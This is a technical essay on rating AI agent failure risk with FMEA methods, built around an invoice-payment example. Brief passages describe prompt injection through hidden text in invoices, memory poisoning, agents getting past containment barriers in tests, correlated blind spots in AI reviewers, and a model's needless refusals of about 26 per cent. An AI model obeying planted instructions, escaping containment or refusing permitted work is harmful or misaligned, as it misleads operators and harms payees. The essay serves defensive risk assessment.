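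E = q × [1 + (1 − c) + (1 − c)² + … + (1 − c)ⁿ⁻¹] = q × [1 − (1 − c)ⁿ] / c

If each step of a 50-step task has a 1 per cent chance of introducing an error (q = 0.01, n = 50), the expected number of errors left at the end, E, is 0.5 without checking. If each later step catches a tenth of the remaining errors (c = 0.1), E falls to about 0.1, and the chance of an error-free result rises from 61 to about 91 per cent. For very long tasks, E levels off at q / c, so even weak checking can keep errors from accumulating, as long as it happens at every step.

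But an uncorrected error can also cause new ones, as when later drafts copy a wrong bank account. Suppose each surviving error produces m new errors per step on average. The number of old errors changes by a factor of (1 − c)(1 + m) at each step, so they die out if the factor is below 1 and multiply if it is above 1. With c still at 0.1 and m at 0.2, the factor is 1.08, and the expected number of errors after 50 steps is about 5.7 instead of 0.1. A team that can't estimate m precisely can at least ask whether errors in this task tend to cause new ones.

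### From a failure to an expected loss

Srivastava and Sah's model covers what happens after a failure. They split the expected loss from a decision into three factors:

E[loss] = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

P(F) is the probability that the system fails. P(H | F, A) is the probability that a failure leads to harm, given the level of automation A. E[S | H] is the average size of the loss when harm occurs. The model is Bayesian because a company can start with a base rate for harm in its field and update it as incidents come in.

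Suppose the invoice system gets one account number in 200 wrong, the clerk stops nine out of ten of these errors, and a misdirected payment costs £4,000 on average. The expected loss is 0.005 × 0.1 × £4,000, or £2 per invoice. If the system releases payments without any check, every wrong number leads to a misdirected payment and the expected loss rises to £20 per invoice, even though the model is just as accurate.

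The framework scores automation (A) from 0 to 1, using the highest of three component scores on the reasoning that one weak point is enough to let a failure through. The first component is who decides, scored 0 if a person decides, 0.5 if a person approves the system's choice, and 1 if the system decides. The other two are how hard it is to override the system and how long it takes to detect a failure.

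This rule is too blunt because a system that decides for itself scores 1 even if someone can detect and stop a failure within seconds, so better monitoring can't lower its score. Srivastava and Sah's own examples don't follow the rule. They give Knight Capital's fully autonomous trading a 0.9 rather than 1, and they give a lending system whose larger approvals need human review a 0.1, although human approval alone should make it at least 0.5.

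The model has no field data behind it. The lending example assumes 1,000 applications a month, a 3 per cent failure rate and $50,000 of harm per incident. If 85 per cent of failures get through, the monthly loss is $1,275,000, and if 15 per cent do, it is $225,000. Those percentages are also assumptions, so the example illustrates the arithmetic but can't show that human review reduces losses that much. The Knight Capital calculation is worse because it treats a single loss as an average and the automation level as a probability. It divides the actual loss by an assumed maximum of $500 million and by the automation level of 0.9, and concludes that the deployment had a 98 per cent chance of failing. Srivastava and Sah leave proper validation to future work and estimate that it would take more than 500 incidents.

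Two assumptions also limit the model's use. It treats harm as certain once a failed output is executed, which is wrong if, say, the bank returns the payment in time. It also assumes that automation doesn't affect how often the system fails. Srivastava and Sah concede that this may not hold for Knight Capital, where heavy automation may have discouraged testing. The three factors still help organise the discussion, because they separate the quality of the AI model from the permissions it has. A company should estimate them from its own counts.

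### Testing independence between steps

Real agents don't follow pⁿ closely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* also finds that models' accuracy per step changes during long tasks and that they sometimes correct their own mistakes. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls independent compounding a "useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law".

The survey's best example is Vending-Bench, a 2025 test in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that broke down and rarely recovered. The breakdowns were not clearly connected to how full the model's working memory was. Those models are old now, but the pattern matters for risk rating because an average success rate of 61 per cent could mean that every run carries the same moderate risk, or that most runs go well and the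 rest collapse. In the second case, a rule that stops a run at the first signs of collapse may help more than another small improvement in accuracy.

Results from one kind of task don't carry over to another. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) presents a set of test tasks, based partly on the carmakers' FMEA handbook, in which the number of steps steadily rises. Agents that control a body or robot can fail abruptly after a few actions, while web agents can remain reliable over a similar number of steps.

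The timing of errors is another reason for doubt. In the model with repair, about two-thirds of the surviving errors in a 50-step task come from the last ten steps, because earlier errors have had more chances to be caught. Wang and colleagues found instead that fatal mistakes enter early, partly because their method records the earliest mistake that led to the failure. But they also found that when agents changed their plans after noticing trouble, the agents usually kept the belief that had caused it. Agents seem to carry an error into later steps more often than they test it, so a constant catch rate c is probably too optimistic for agents that check their own work.

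A company can measure how far its own task departs from the formula by running versions with 5, 20 and 50 steps a few hundred times each and comparing the success rates with pⁿ. If the long version does much worse than predicted, early errors are making later ones more likely, and if it does better, something is correcting errors along the way.

Engineers can also directly model how errors in one module depend on errors in others. Pan and colleagues describe a simulator study of a self-driving car's perception software, in which researchers injected errors into the modules that detect objects and locate the car. The study's model included a separate error rate for each module and a term for errors triggered by the other modules. It fitted the data better than models that treated the modules as independent. Nobody seems to have comparable records from AI agents in everyday use.

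### When the checks share the same mistake

Companies often add a second reviewer to catch errors the first misses. If each reviewer misses 10 per cent of errors and their misses are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent, of errors.

Now suppose that a tenth of each reviewer's misses have a shared cause, such as an outdated supplier record that both of them consult. This cause makes both miss 0.1 × 10 per cent, or 1 per cent, of all errors. The other 9 per cent of misses are independent, and they coincide in 0.09 × 0.09, or 0.81 per cent, of cases. The total is about 1.8 per cent, nearly double the first estimate. Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure, and they call the shared fraction beta (β). For a miss rate u, the approximate formula is:

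P(both miss) = βu + [(1 − β)u]²

A third reviewer with the same 10 per cent miss rate helps much less than one might expect:

| Share of misses with a common cause | Two reviewers both miss | Three reviewers all miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 5.0% |
| 100% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

Measurements on AI systems are closer to the bottom of this table than the top. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) ran 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed work to another, using fixed scoring rules and a preregistered plan. When both agents used the same model, they failed 39.4 and 37.2 per cent of the tasks. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed in 14.6 per cent of tasks, but both failed in 36.3 per cent. In the beta formula, that would make the shared fraction roughly 95 per cent.

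The handoff could explain some of this overlap, since bad work from the first agent can cause the second to fail. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore also tested agents that never saw each other's output, and the overlap remained. Replacing one agent with a different vendor's model reduced the overlap, but both agents still failed in 33 per cent of tasks, against 14 per cent expected by chance. The experiments relied mainly on one small model, so the exact figures may not apply to stronger ones.

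Stronger models may not make more independent errors, though. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. When one model graded another, it gave weaker models too much credit because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

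Later studies found similar overlaps in quite different work:

| Study | Task | Shared error | Effect of combining models |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) | Legal multiple-choice questions | Models that failed chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time | A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%; the best single model scored 90.5% |
| *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) | Rough numerical estimates | Average correlation of 0.83 between models' errors, or 0.64 to 0.67 with less weight on extreme values | On one question set, averaging 15 models did not reduce their shared bias |
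| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) | Forecasts on 568 questions | Average correlation of 0.77 between three models' errors | Three models were only slightly more informative than one |

The legal result is the most useful for anyone planning a panel of models. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but a majority vote couldn't identify which one. The forecasting figure needs more caution because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, so some correlation is inevitable. The human range of 0.1 to 0.3 that the study gives for comparison also comes from earlier research.

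Studies disagree on whether choosing a reviewer model from a different vendor reduces shared errors. Kim and colleagues found more shared errors among models from the same vendor, but Bhardwaj and colleagues found no consistent benefit from changing vendor once the models already differed. The study of numerical estimates found no clear difference between models of the same family and others. A different model is probably worth having as a reviewer, but knowing its vendor isn't enough to tell how independent it is. To measure that, the company has to give both models the same set of known errors and count how many they both miss.

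Mistakes can also share a cause outside the models. Two different models that read the same outdated record can make the same mistake, and so can a clerk who relies on the system's summary. Keeping agents apart isn't a reliable safeguard either, because agents in the cybersecurity tests that Pan and colleagues cite got past barriers meant to contain them.

The layout of a multi-agent system also affects how errors spread. Pan and colleagues note that a chain of agents can lose evidence through repeated summaries, a central coordinator can pass one mistake to every agent, and a closely connected group can reach a false consensus as its agents persuade one another. Adding an agent helps only if it brings new evidence or performs a meaningful check.

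### A rating scale for propagation

Pan and colleagues suggest measuring how many steps an error passes through, how many places it reaches, how much it multiplies, how far the system depends on a central agent, and how well the system recovers. They don't turn these measures into ratings. The scale below is a proposal, not based on any standard, and uses the first three measures to rate how far an error can spread before the first mandatory, independent check. The detection rating covers how well that check works, and reversibility covers how far the effects can be undone.

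| Level | Reach before the first independent check | What the team can observe |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Contained | The error stays in a draft | The system can write only to the draft area, and nobody can use the draft until the check is complete |
| 2. Handed on | One person or system inside the organisation acts on it | The log shows one handover and one recipient |
| 3. Shared | Several people, systems or tasks inside the organisation use it | The output enters a common record, and access logs identify its readers |
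| 4. External | It reaches an outside person or system | A payment, message, order or filing can leave without a check |
| 5. Spreading | It keeps producing new errors, or nobody can list everyone it has reached | The output feeds an agent's memory, a template, training data or public copies |

If more than one level applies, the team uses the highest. The team can test the rating by planting a known error in a copy of the system, following it through the logs, and counting the handovers, the places it reaches and the new errors it causes. The propagation rating is separate from severity. For example, a misdirected £10 payment is level 4 for propagation but S0 or S1 for severity.

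The original invoice task is level 1 if the clerk compares each draft with the invoice and a reliable supplier record. Letting the system edit supplier records would raise the task to at least level 3, and letting it release payments would raise it to level 4. The task is also level 4 if the clerk checks the draft only against the system's own match report, because a person then approves every payment without independent information about whether the account number is right.

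## Context quality and how often failures occur

How often an AI task fails depends partly on the model and partly on the information the model works from, which engineers call its context. This includes the instructions, any documents the system retrieves, its memory of earlier work, the results its tools return, and the background people take for granted and never write down. For example, a clerk may know that one supplier always sends its March invoice twice, but the system can't use that fact if nobody has put it in a file.

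Tasks differ in how much context they need. Three researchers at Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, call this "contextuality": how much outside information, history or awareness of its surroundings a task requires, and how sensitive that information is. Converting dates from one format to another needs almost none, so poor records can't do much damage there. Paying an invoice needs a lot, and any of it can be defective:

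| Defect | Example in the invoice task |
|---|---|
| Missing | The search doesn't return the purchase order |
| Wrong | Someone once typed two digits of the account number in the wrong order |
| Stale | The system's memory holds an account that the supplier closed in spring |
| Out of scope | The record is correct, but for another branch of the same firm |
| Contradictory | Two records give different account numbers |
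| Excessive | The search returns 400 pages of letters to and from the supplier |
| Planted | A fraudster's invoice contains hidden text that tells the system to use a new account |

### Context as an operational design domain

Carmakers state the conditions under which an automated driving feature is meant to work, such as dry motorways below a certain speed. These conditions are the feature's operational design domain, and good test results within them are little evidence that the feature will work in snow. The proposal is to describe the context of an AI task in the same way, stating the conditions under which a manager may rely on an earlier success rate.

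Simple arithmetic shows why this matters. If the task can meet several kinds of context, its overall failure rate is a weighted sum:

P(failure) = Σ P(context k) × P(failure | context k)

Suppose the invoice system fails on 0.1 per cent of invoices when the supplier record is current and on 70 per cent when it is outdated. A trial using only current records would give a failure rate of 0.1 per cent. If 2 per cent of the records in daily use are outdated, the real rate is about 1.5 per cent. If the person who maintains the records leaves and the outdated share rises to 10 per cent, the failure rate rises to 7.1 per cent, even though the model has not changed.

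Pan and colleagues use a similar idea, the operational envelope, which covers the intended users, kinds of input, assumptions about tools, and expected drift and attacks. In their view, a reliability claim needs an envelope, a definition of failure, and evidence, and the evidence is valid only while conditions stay materially the same.

The comparison with cars does not hold for detection. A car can sense rain or darkness, at least roughly, and hand back control. An AI system can leave its tested conditions without any sign, because an outdated bank account looks just like a current one. (SOTIF engineers would call the outdated record a triggering condition.) A fraudster may also design an invoice to fool the system, whereas bad weather is not deliberate. Engineers know roughly which features of a road matter, but nobody has such a list for text. Unlike drivers, however, companies can improve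 the conditions beforehand by cleaning up their supplier records before the run.

### Missing, wrong and misplaced information

Most experiments on context rely on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program searches a store of documents and adds the best matches to the model's input. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls a context sufficient if it supports a plausible and definite answer. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because there is a Paris in Texas. Adding that he took the train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. The answer doesn't have to be true, so a record that clearly states the wrong bank account would pass a check for sufficiency.

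The strongest models in the study, which are now old, answered 35 to 62 per cent of questions correctly even with insufficient context, partly from what they had learned in training and partly by guessing. More worryingly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84.1 per cent of questions when it had no documents, but only 52 per cent when it had some. Gemini 1.5 Pro's refusal rate fell from 100 to 18.6 per cent, while GPT-4o's hardly changed. Having documents at all seems to have encouraged two of the three models to answer.

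Yang, Ma and Du (2026), in *RAGStress*, damaged the documents on purpose. They turned exam questions from 57 subjects into short reference articles, had a model write 12 corrupted versions of each, and put 700 questions to five models under 15 conditions. Some corrupted articles replaced the right answer with a plausible wrong one, some contradicted it outright, and some contained only filler on the same topic. These are the percentages of correct answers, with the corrupted columns averaged over three degrees of damage:

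| Model | No documents | Clean | False fact | Contradiction | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6 | 99.7 | 74.7 | 89.2 | 99.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.7 | 99.4 | 52.2 | 51.0 | 98.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.1 | 99.9 | 50.4 | 65.0 | 98.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.1 | 100.0 | 29.9 | 42.1 | 99.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.3 | 98.6 | 27.2 | 31.7 | 94.0 |

The five models score almost the same with clean documents. With false documents, their scores range from 27 to 75 per cent, and all five do worse than with no documents. A model's general ability is a poor guide to how well it handles false documents. Qwen3-32B beats Opus 4.6 without documents but scores less than half as much as Opus with false ones. A company therefore can't use a failure rate measured on a different model.

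The scores in the filler column look implausibly high. Llama scores 42 per cent with no documents and 94 per cent with documents that supposedly contain nothing useful, so the filler must often have revealed the answer. The experiment therefore doesn't show that irrelevant material is harmless. Typing errors also appear to do little harm, with 88 to 97 per cent of answers correct, but the mistyped articles still named the right option. A typing error in an account number would be more serious when the number itself is the answer.

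True information can mislead a model too. *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) uses 959 multiple-choice questions, such as what the minimum wage in a given state was on a given date. The researchers gave each model either a true figure for a different year, place or entity, or a false figure for the correct one. They tested six open-weight models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, including versions of Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3, on questions each model had already answered correctly without added information.

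| Extra context | Switched to the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| True, but about something else | 29.3% |
| False | 75.4% |
| True but about something else, plus the correct passage | 0.9% |
| False, plus the correct passage | 21.0% |

In the last case, models switched 38.1 per cent of the time when the false passage came before the correct one, but 3.9 per cent of the time when it came after. The models were fairly small and had to answer with a single letter and no reasoning, so stronger systems may do better.

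The distinction matters for old supplier records, because adding a date turns what amounts to a false statement about today into a true statement about the past. If the figures also hold for supplier records, dating every record would help even when the current one is missing from the search results. Dates alone wouldn't be enough, though. When Wang, Chu and colleagues asked the models directly whether a passage applied to the question, they recognised only 62.4 per cent of the mismatches, and even after recognising one, they chose the wrong answer 20.3 per cent of the time.

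Telling a model to abstain when it lacks information helps mainly when the information is missing, and less when it is misleading. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) tested three small models, Phi-4-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on the same questions with supportive, degraded, missing and misleading passages. When told to abstain if the context was insufficient, the models answered at most 3 per cent of the questions whose answer was missing. They answered 41.6 per cent of the questions for which one passage contained a planted error, and 63 per cent of those answers repeated the error. Checking each answer against what the model had learned in training reduced the 41.6 per cent to 13.3 per cent, but also rejected many correct answers.

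Larger models can detect when two sources disagree, which is easier than detecting that a document is wrong. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 caught every contradiction and declined to answer, while many other models relied on one source. This caution also gave it the highest rate of needless refusals, about 26 per cent compared with 6.5 per cent for GPT-5. The same model did badly on the contradictions in Yang and colleagues' experiment, probably because it never received the correct article and had to pick one of four options.

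### Too much information

Supplying more documents is the usual remedy for missing information, but longer inputs can also cause failures. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested whether models fail on long inputs because they can't find the relevant part or because they can't use it. They put everything a model needed at the start, the question at the end and padding in between, and separately checked whether the model could repeat the relevant text word for word.

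Researchers padded 1,000 exam questions to 30,000 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word). Llama 3.1 8B repeated 970 of the questions perfectly, but its accuracy on them still fell by 24.2 per cent. Accuracy also fell when the padding was blank spaces, so distraction can't be the whole explanation.

The effect on stronger models was smaller and less consistent. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o lost 1 percentage point on exam questions and 7 on school mathematics, while a Gemini model gained 6 on school mathematics. Claude 3.5's reported loss of 68 points on exam questions may be unreliable, because the results list identical figures for two of its other tasks, which suggests a copying error somewhere in its rows.

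Newer models still lose accuracy on long inputs, mostly in work that draws on many details at once. In *LOCA-bench* (2026), which tests agents, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 96 per cent of tasks with 8,000 tokens of description. Accuracy fell across models as the descriptions grew, and a gap opened between GPT-5.2 and weaker models at around 32,000 tokens. *CL-bench* (2026) measures how well models learn new material from their context, and the best result on the longest inputs was only 16.2 per cent, by GPT-5.1. *Context Rot* (2025) reports the same tendency in 18 models, but its publisher, Chroma, sells a retrieval database and so has an interest in shorter inputs. Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception in *SagaScale* (2026), answering questions about whole novels equally well at every length, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash declined.

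The type of error matters as well as the rate. *GPT-5 vs Other LLMs in Long Short-Context Performance* (2026) tested four models on classifying social media posts. At 20,000 posts, accuracy fell to between 50 and 53 per cent, but about 95 per cent of GPT-5's positive results were still correct, so most of its errors must have been positive posts it missed. A system that searches a large ledger for duplicate payments might behave the same way. If so, the duplicates it reports would deserve attention, but a report of no duplicates would be weak evidence that the ledger contains none.

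Length is only one source of difficulty. Jain and Velingker (2026), in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, asked GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Opus 4.6 and several open models to find a run of alphabetically ordered words in lists of about 128,000 tokens. Some of the leading models did well on the basic version. Their accuracy fell sharply when the list also contained eight near misses, each with one pair of words swapped, and depended heavily on whether these were clustered or scattered. Supplier files contain many near misses, such as old invoices with nearly the same amount. A trial should therefore use files as long and as cluttered as the real ones.

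### Estimating occurrence from trials

For many AI tasks, a team can estimate occurrence by running old cases for which it knows the right answer.

If the true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the failure rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln 0.05 / n ≈ 3 / n

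After 300 clean runs, the company can claim only that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. A system that gets one invoice in 200 wrong would still complete 300 runs without an error about 22 per cent of the time. If the trial produces failures, the bound rises to about 4.7/n for one failure, 6.3/n for two and 7.8/n for three, where n is the number of runs. The occurrence rating should use this bound rather than the observed rate, which is zero after a clean trial.

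Safety engineers use the same arithmetic on a larger scale. The general functional safety standard IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. According to *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020), the highest allowed probability of failure each time the system is called on is 0.1 for SIL 1 and 0.0001 for SIL 4.

| Clean runs | Failure rate below | Corresponding limit |
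|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | SIL 1, per demand |
| 300 | 1% | |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | SIL 4, per demand |

Processing 30 invoices without error isn't enough to qualify a system for SIL 1, because the level also requires strict development. The AI's errors also can't take up the whole failure allowance. In their example, Braband and Schäbe reserve half of it for hardware faults, which would double the required number of error-free runs to 60.

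For systems that run continuously, they call for 3 million failure-free hours at SIL 1 and 300 million at SIL 4. One machine would need about 340 years to meet the SIL 1 requirement and 34,000 years to meet the SIL 4 requirement. A thousand machines in constant use would need about four months and 34 years. The SIL 4 requirement is only 100 times the SIL 1 requirement, while the limits per demand are 1,000 times apart. The SIL 1 figure may be ten times stricter than necessary, since 300,000 hours would be enough to show fewer than one failure per 100,000 hours, the standard's ceiling for that level.

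Braband and Schäbe conclude that such hours are so hard to collect that assessors have to analyse the model itself. They demonstrate the analysis on a classifier with a single input variable, where the mathematics is already awkward. Nobody could analyse a large language model this way, so a company with an invoice system has to rely on trials and make only modest claims.

The 3/n rule also depends on how the company picks its trials. Running 30 invoices ten times each doesn't amount to 300 independent runs, because a smudged scan will be smudged in all ten of its runs. If the marker misses half the failures, the bound will also be half as large as it should be. Most importantly, the trials have to resemble the real work. If 2 per cent of supplier records are outdated, 300 random invoices will include about six that rely on an outdated record, too few to learn much from.

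Testing the bad conditions separately makes more sense. Pan and colleagues recommend accelerated testing, which concentrates trials on the conditions most likely to cause failures, for example by corrupting inputs or making tools fail. The company could run 100 invoices with outdated records and 300 with current ones, then combine the two failure rates in the weighted sum, with weights based on the share of outdated records in its own database.

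### When the estimate lapses

Mechanical parts of the same design, made in the same way, tend to fail at a similar rate from year to year, but an AI task can change overnight. A new model version may read scans better but follow false records more readily. A small prompt edit can change when the system asks for help, a renamed database field can break a tool, and new foreign suppliers can send invoices unlike any in the trial. After any such change, the old bound on the failure rate applies to a system or workload that is no longer in use.

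Attacks are even harder to rate because they have no stable frequency. Smudged scans will probably be about as common next month as this month, but an attacker studies the system, finds something that works and repeats it, so there may be no attacks for a year and then fifty in an afternoon. Setiawan cites earlier work in which five crafted passages per question succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time. Pan and colleagues note that attackers can also plant false entries in an agent's memory through queries alone, and that the effects can outlast the original message. Clean runs on ordinary invoices, however many, are not evidence that such attacks would fail. For planted context, the team should leave the occurrence rating blank, ask who can write to what the system reads, and assume that an attack will work until trials of that attack suggest otherwise.

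Someone might reasonably object that evidence this short-lived isn't worth collecting, because if the vendor updates the model every few weeks, the company will always be relying on a trial of an earlier version.

Repeating the trial partly answers this objection, since a company can rerun 300 stored invoices overnight, while a carmaker can't rerun centuries of driving. The company should record the model version, prompt, tools and document store used for each result. The identifier a provider returns may not be enough to establish the version. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), a study of how often coding models invent software packages, lists the identifier that each provider returned during the tests in April 2026. For DeepSeek V3.2, that identifier was only an alias, which a provider can later point at a different model. A company that rents a model by its alias may not know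 when its evidence no longer applies.

The company also needs to decide in advance which changes require a new trial. Pan and colleagues recommend documenting every change to a prompt, policy, model, tool or workflow and retesting whatever it affects. If a system rewrites its own memory or settings, they treat each update it keeps as a new version. A new model requires the full set of trials, but a new supplier database might require rerunning only the cases that depend on it. Each trial should include some new invoices, because developers who keep adjusting a prompt to the same 300 will end up with a system that does well on those but not necessarily on others.

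Between trials, the company can track failures as they come in, commonly with a cumulative sum chart. Suppose the accepted failure rate is 0.5 per cent and the company wants to know soon if it has risen to 2 per cent. Each failure adds ln(0.02/0.005), or 1.39, to a running score, and each success subtracts about 0.015. The score never goes below zero. With an alarm threshold of 4, four failures within about a hundred invoices would set off the alarm, and so would three almost in a row. A lower threshold gives earlier warnings but more false alarms.

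Monitoring needs to record how much work the system did as well as how often it failed. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 occasions when self-driving test cars from four companies left autonomous mode in California. The companies ranked differently by raw count than by events per mile. The events also varied more than a simple model of independent failures predicts. Waymo's apparent improvement was borderline under that model and disappeared once the analysis allowed for the extra variation. AI failures may cluster in the same way, for instance when one bad record causes errors in a whole afternoon's payments.

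These replies resolve the objection for frequent tasks with mild consequences. They don't help much with a task that runs twice a year, or with one where the first failure would be a disaster, because an alarm that triggers only after four failures comes too late. For such tasks, the team shouldn't accept weak safeguards because of a low occurrence rating.

### A scale for context quality

This scale is a proposal, loosely based on Setiawan's four conditions. Its order reflects the finding that models perform better when context has gaps than when it has errors.

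| Level | State of the context | Failure rate the team may use |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Controlled | Everything the task needs is present, dated and current, and only trusted staff can change it | The rate from trials under the same conditions |
| 2. Incomplete | Something may be missing, but what is there is reliable | The rate from trials with the same gaps, where a request for help counts as a success |
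| 3. Crowded | The right information is there, among old versions, similar names or far more text than the task needs | The rate from trials at full length, with look-alikes included |
| 4. Unverified | Sources may be wrong, outdated or in conflict, and nobody has checked | The rate from trials with false information; without such trials, assume the system repeats the error |
| 5. Open | Outsiders can change what the system reads, and nothing independent confirms it | None; assume an attack succeeds |

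The context quality level determines which trials the team may use for the occurrence rating. The team doesn't also multiply occurrence by the level, because bad context already raises the failure rate and multiplying would count its effect twice.

The invoice task is at level 5 if the system copies the bank account from the invoice, because anyone can send an invoice. Taking the account from the supplier record is better, if staff confirm every change of bank details by calling a number they already have. The database may still contain similar supplier names and old versions of the record, which would put the task at level 3 until someone cleans it up. The model also still reads the text of each invoice, so the team should hide a few false instructions in its trial invoices and check how the system responds.

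## Observability: whether a failure is noticed

An FMEA team uses the detection rating to estimate how many wrong account numbers the clerk would stop. Trial runs of the invoice system only show how often it gets an account number wrong.

### What the detection rating measures

A detection rating of 10, the worst in *PFMEA Severity Occurence Detection Criteria*, means that no known control can detect the failure. The rating depends on the control in place, so even with the same AI system, a wrong digit might get a 2 at a company that compares every draft with a reliable record and a 10 at one that pays without checking.

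A control can also detect the cause of a failure. The NPTEL engineering course *Product Quality Improvement* defines detection as the ability to find a potential cause or the failure itself before the part reaches its next user. By this definition, an accounts team that finds an outdated supplier record in its weekly review has detected the cause before the system writes a wrong draft.

Most detection ranks have labels such as "high" and "moderately high", without percentages. *Objective Detection Ranking Guidelines for Performing Process Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (1999) calls the criteria of its day "very subjective". The 2019 carmakers' handbook gives more weight to how well proven a test is. A correction sheet from AIAG (2020), the US industry group that co-published the handbook, gives rank 7 to a new, unproven test method. A newly bought AI reviewer would start at about 7 on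 that scale, even if it did well in the sales demonstration.

These ratings mostly concern tests before release. SAE International's *J1739* (2021) adds a supplement on monitoring and system response for failures in use. According to Quality Training Portal, the supplement replaces the detection rating with a monitoring rating because a product that detects its own failure may be able to respond and reduce the harm. Accendo Reliability's *Example of In-service Detection Scale* (2018) gives rank 1 to continuous automatic monitoring that detects the failure and rank 8 to unplanned offline inspection.

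An AI team could use that scale, but how often a check runs is a poor guide to which errors it can catch. A program that checks that every account number has eight digits runs continuously and still passes any wrong number of that length.

### Diagnostic coverage

For electronic hardware, ISO 26262 asks for a number. Diagnostic coverage is the share of a part's faults that a safety mechanism detects. *Formal Analysis of SEU Mitigation for Early Dependability and Performability Analysis* (2017) writes it as a conditional probability, which engineers can check by injecting faults:

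C = P(detection | fault)

*Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics* (2016) gives an example from power steering. A circuit that drives the steering motor has an estimated failure rate of 28 FIT (failures per billion hours), and a fault there could turn the wheels without a command. A safety mechanism checks whether the motor current is plausible and cuts the power if it isn't. With 90 per cent coverage, 2.8 FIT remain uncovered. The other 25.2 FIT are dangerous only if the safety mechanism has also failed, for instance because a relay is stuck.

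The single-point fault metric extends this to all the safety-related hardware. *ACCESS* (2024), which describes a method for engineering safety-critical systems, gives the formula, here in words:

Single-point fault metric = 1 − (failure rate of dangerous faults that no mechanism covers / failure rate of all faults)

A second metric covers latent faults, which Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions* describes as faults that no safety mechanism detects and the driver does not notice in time. The stuck relay is one such fault, so the car tests the relay at every start. Texas Instruments (2020) lists the targets in the middle columns of the table below. The last column is not from ISO 26262.

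| ASIL | Single-point target | Latent-fault target | Planted errors a reviewer must catch without a miss to show the single-point figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 90% | 60% | About 30 |
| C | 97% | 80% | About 100 |
| D | 99% | 90% | About 300 |

To get a comparable figure for an AI task, the company needs to test the reviewer with errors whose right answers it already knows. Staff plant wrong account numbers among ordinary drafts, don't tell the reviewer which drafts they changed, and count how many the reviewer stops. They must also ensure that no planted draft can become a payment. The numbers in the last column come from the 3/n rule for trials with no misses, at 95 per cent confidence. If the reviewer catches 45 of 50 planted errors, the true coverage could be as low as 80 per cent.

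The latent-fault metric also has a useful counterpart in AI-driven tasks, because a checking program can stop working without anyone noticing, and a clerk can fall into the habit of approving everything. Planting one error each morning would serve much the same purpose as the relay test.

Meeting one of these percentages wouldn't earn an AI task an ASIL. Texas Instruments points out that the hardware metrics exclude systematic failures, which come from flaws in design or development. Many AI errors are closer to systematic failures than to a worn-out circuit, because the same outdated record tends to produce the same wrong account every time. A coverage figure for smudged digits therefore doesn't apply to outdated records, and the team needs one for each failure mode. Suppose the clerk checks drafts against the same supplier database that the system uses:

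| Failure mode | Errors per 10,000 invoices | Coverage | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread digit | 30 | 90% | 3 |
| Supplier with a similar name | 10 | 80% | 2 |
| Outdated supplier record | 10 | 0% | 10 |
| Total | 50 | 70% | 15 |

Making the clerk more careful about digits could prevent at most three of the 15 wrong payments. Total coverage is also a weak target because it can rise without preventing any wrong payments. If the system crashed on another 450 invoices and the clerk noticed every crash, coverage would rise to 97 per cent, but the same 15 payments would still be wrong. ISO 26262 also sets an absolute limit, which is 10 FIT for ASIL D, and an AI team should likewise report missed errors per 10,000 tasks alongside the percentage.

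### What logs leave out

Asked whether they would notice a failure, companies often point to their logs. Standard formats now exist for recording each model call and agent operation, as Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, observe. But a log supplies only a signal. Someone or something has to check it, and the check has to be able to tell right from wrong:

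P(noticed) = P(signal) × P(checked | signal) × P(recognised | checked)

Suppose a failed database search leaves a log entry 95 per cent of the time, staff read half of these entries, and they recognise the problem in 80 per cent of those they read. The chance that anyone notices the failure is 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 38 per cent. Perfect logging would raise it only to 40 per cent.

A check that doesn't distinguish correct results from incorrect ones is hard to spot because it still produces reports. The audit system that Boston and colleagues tested had a component for comparing documents with one another. An integration fault kept this component from receiving any related documents, but it reported "pass" every time.

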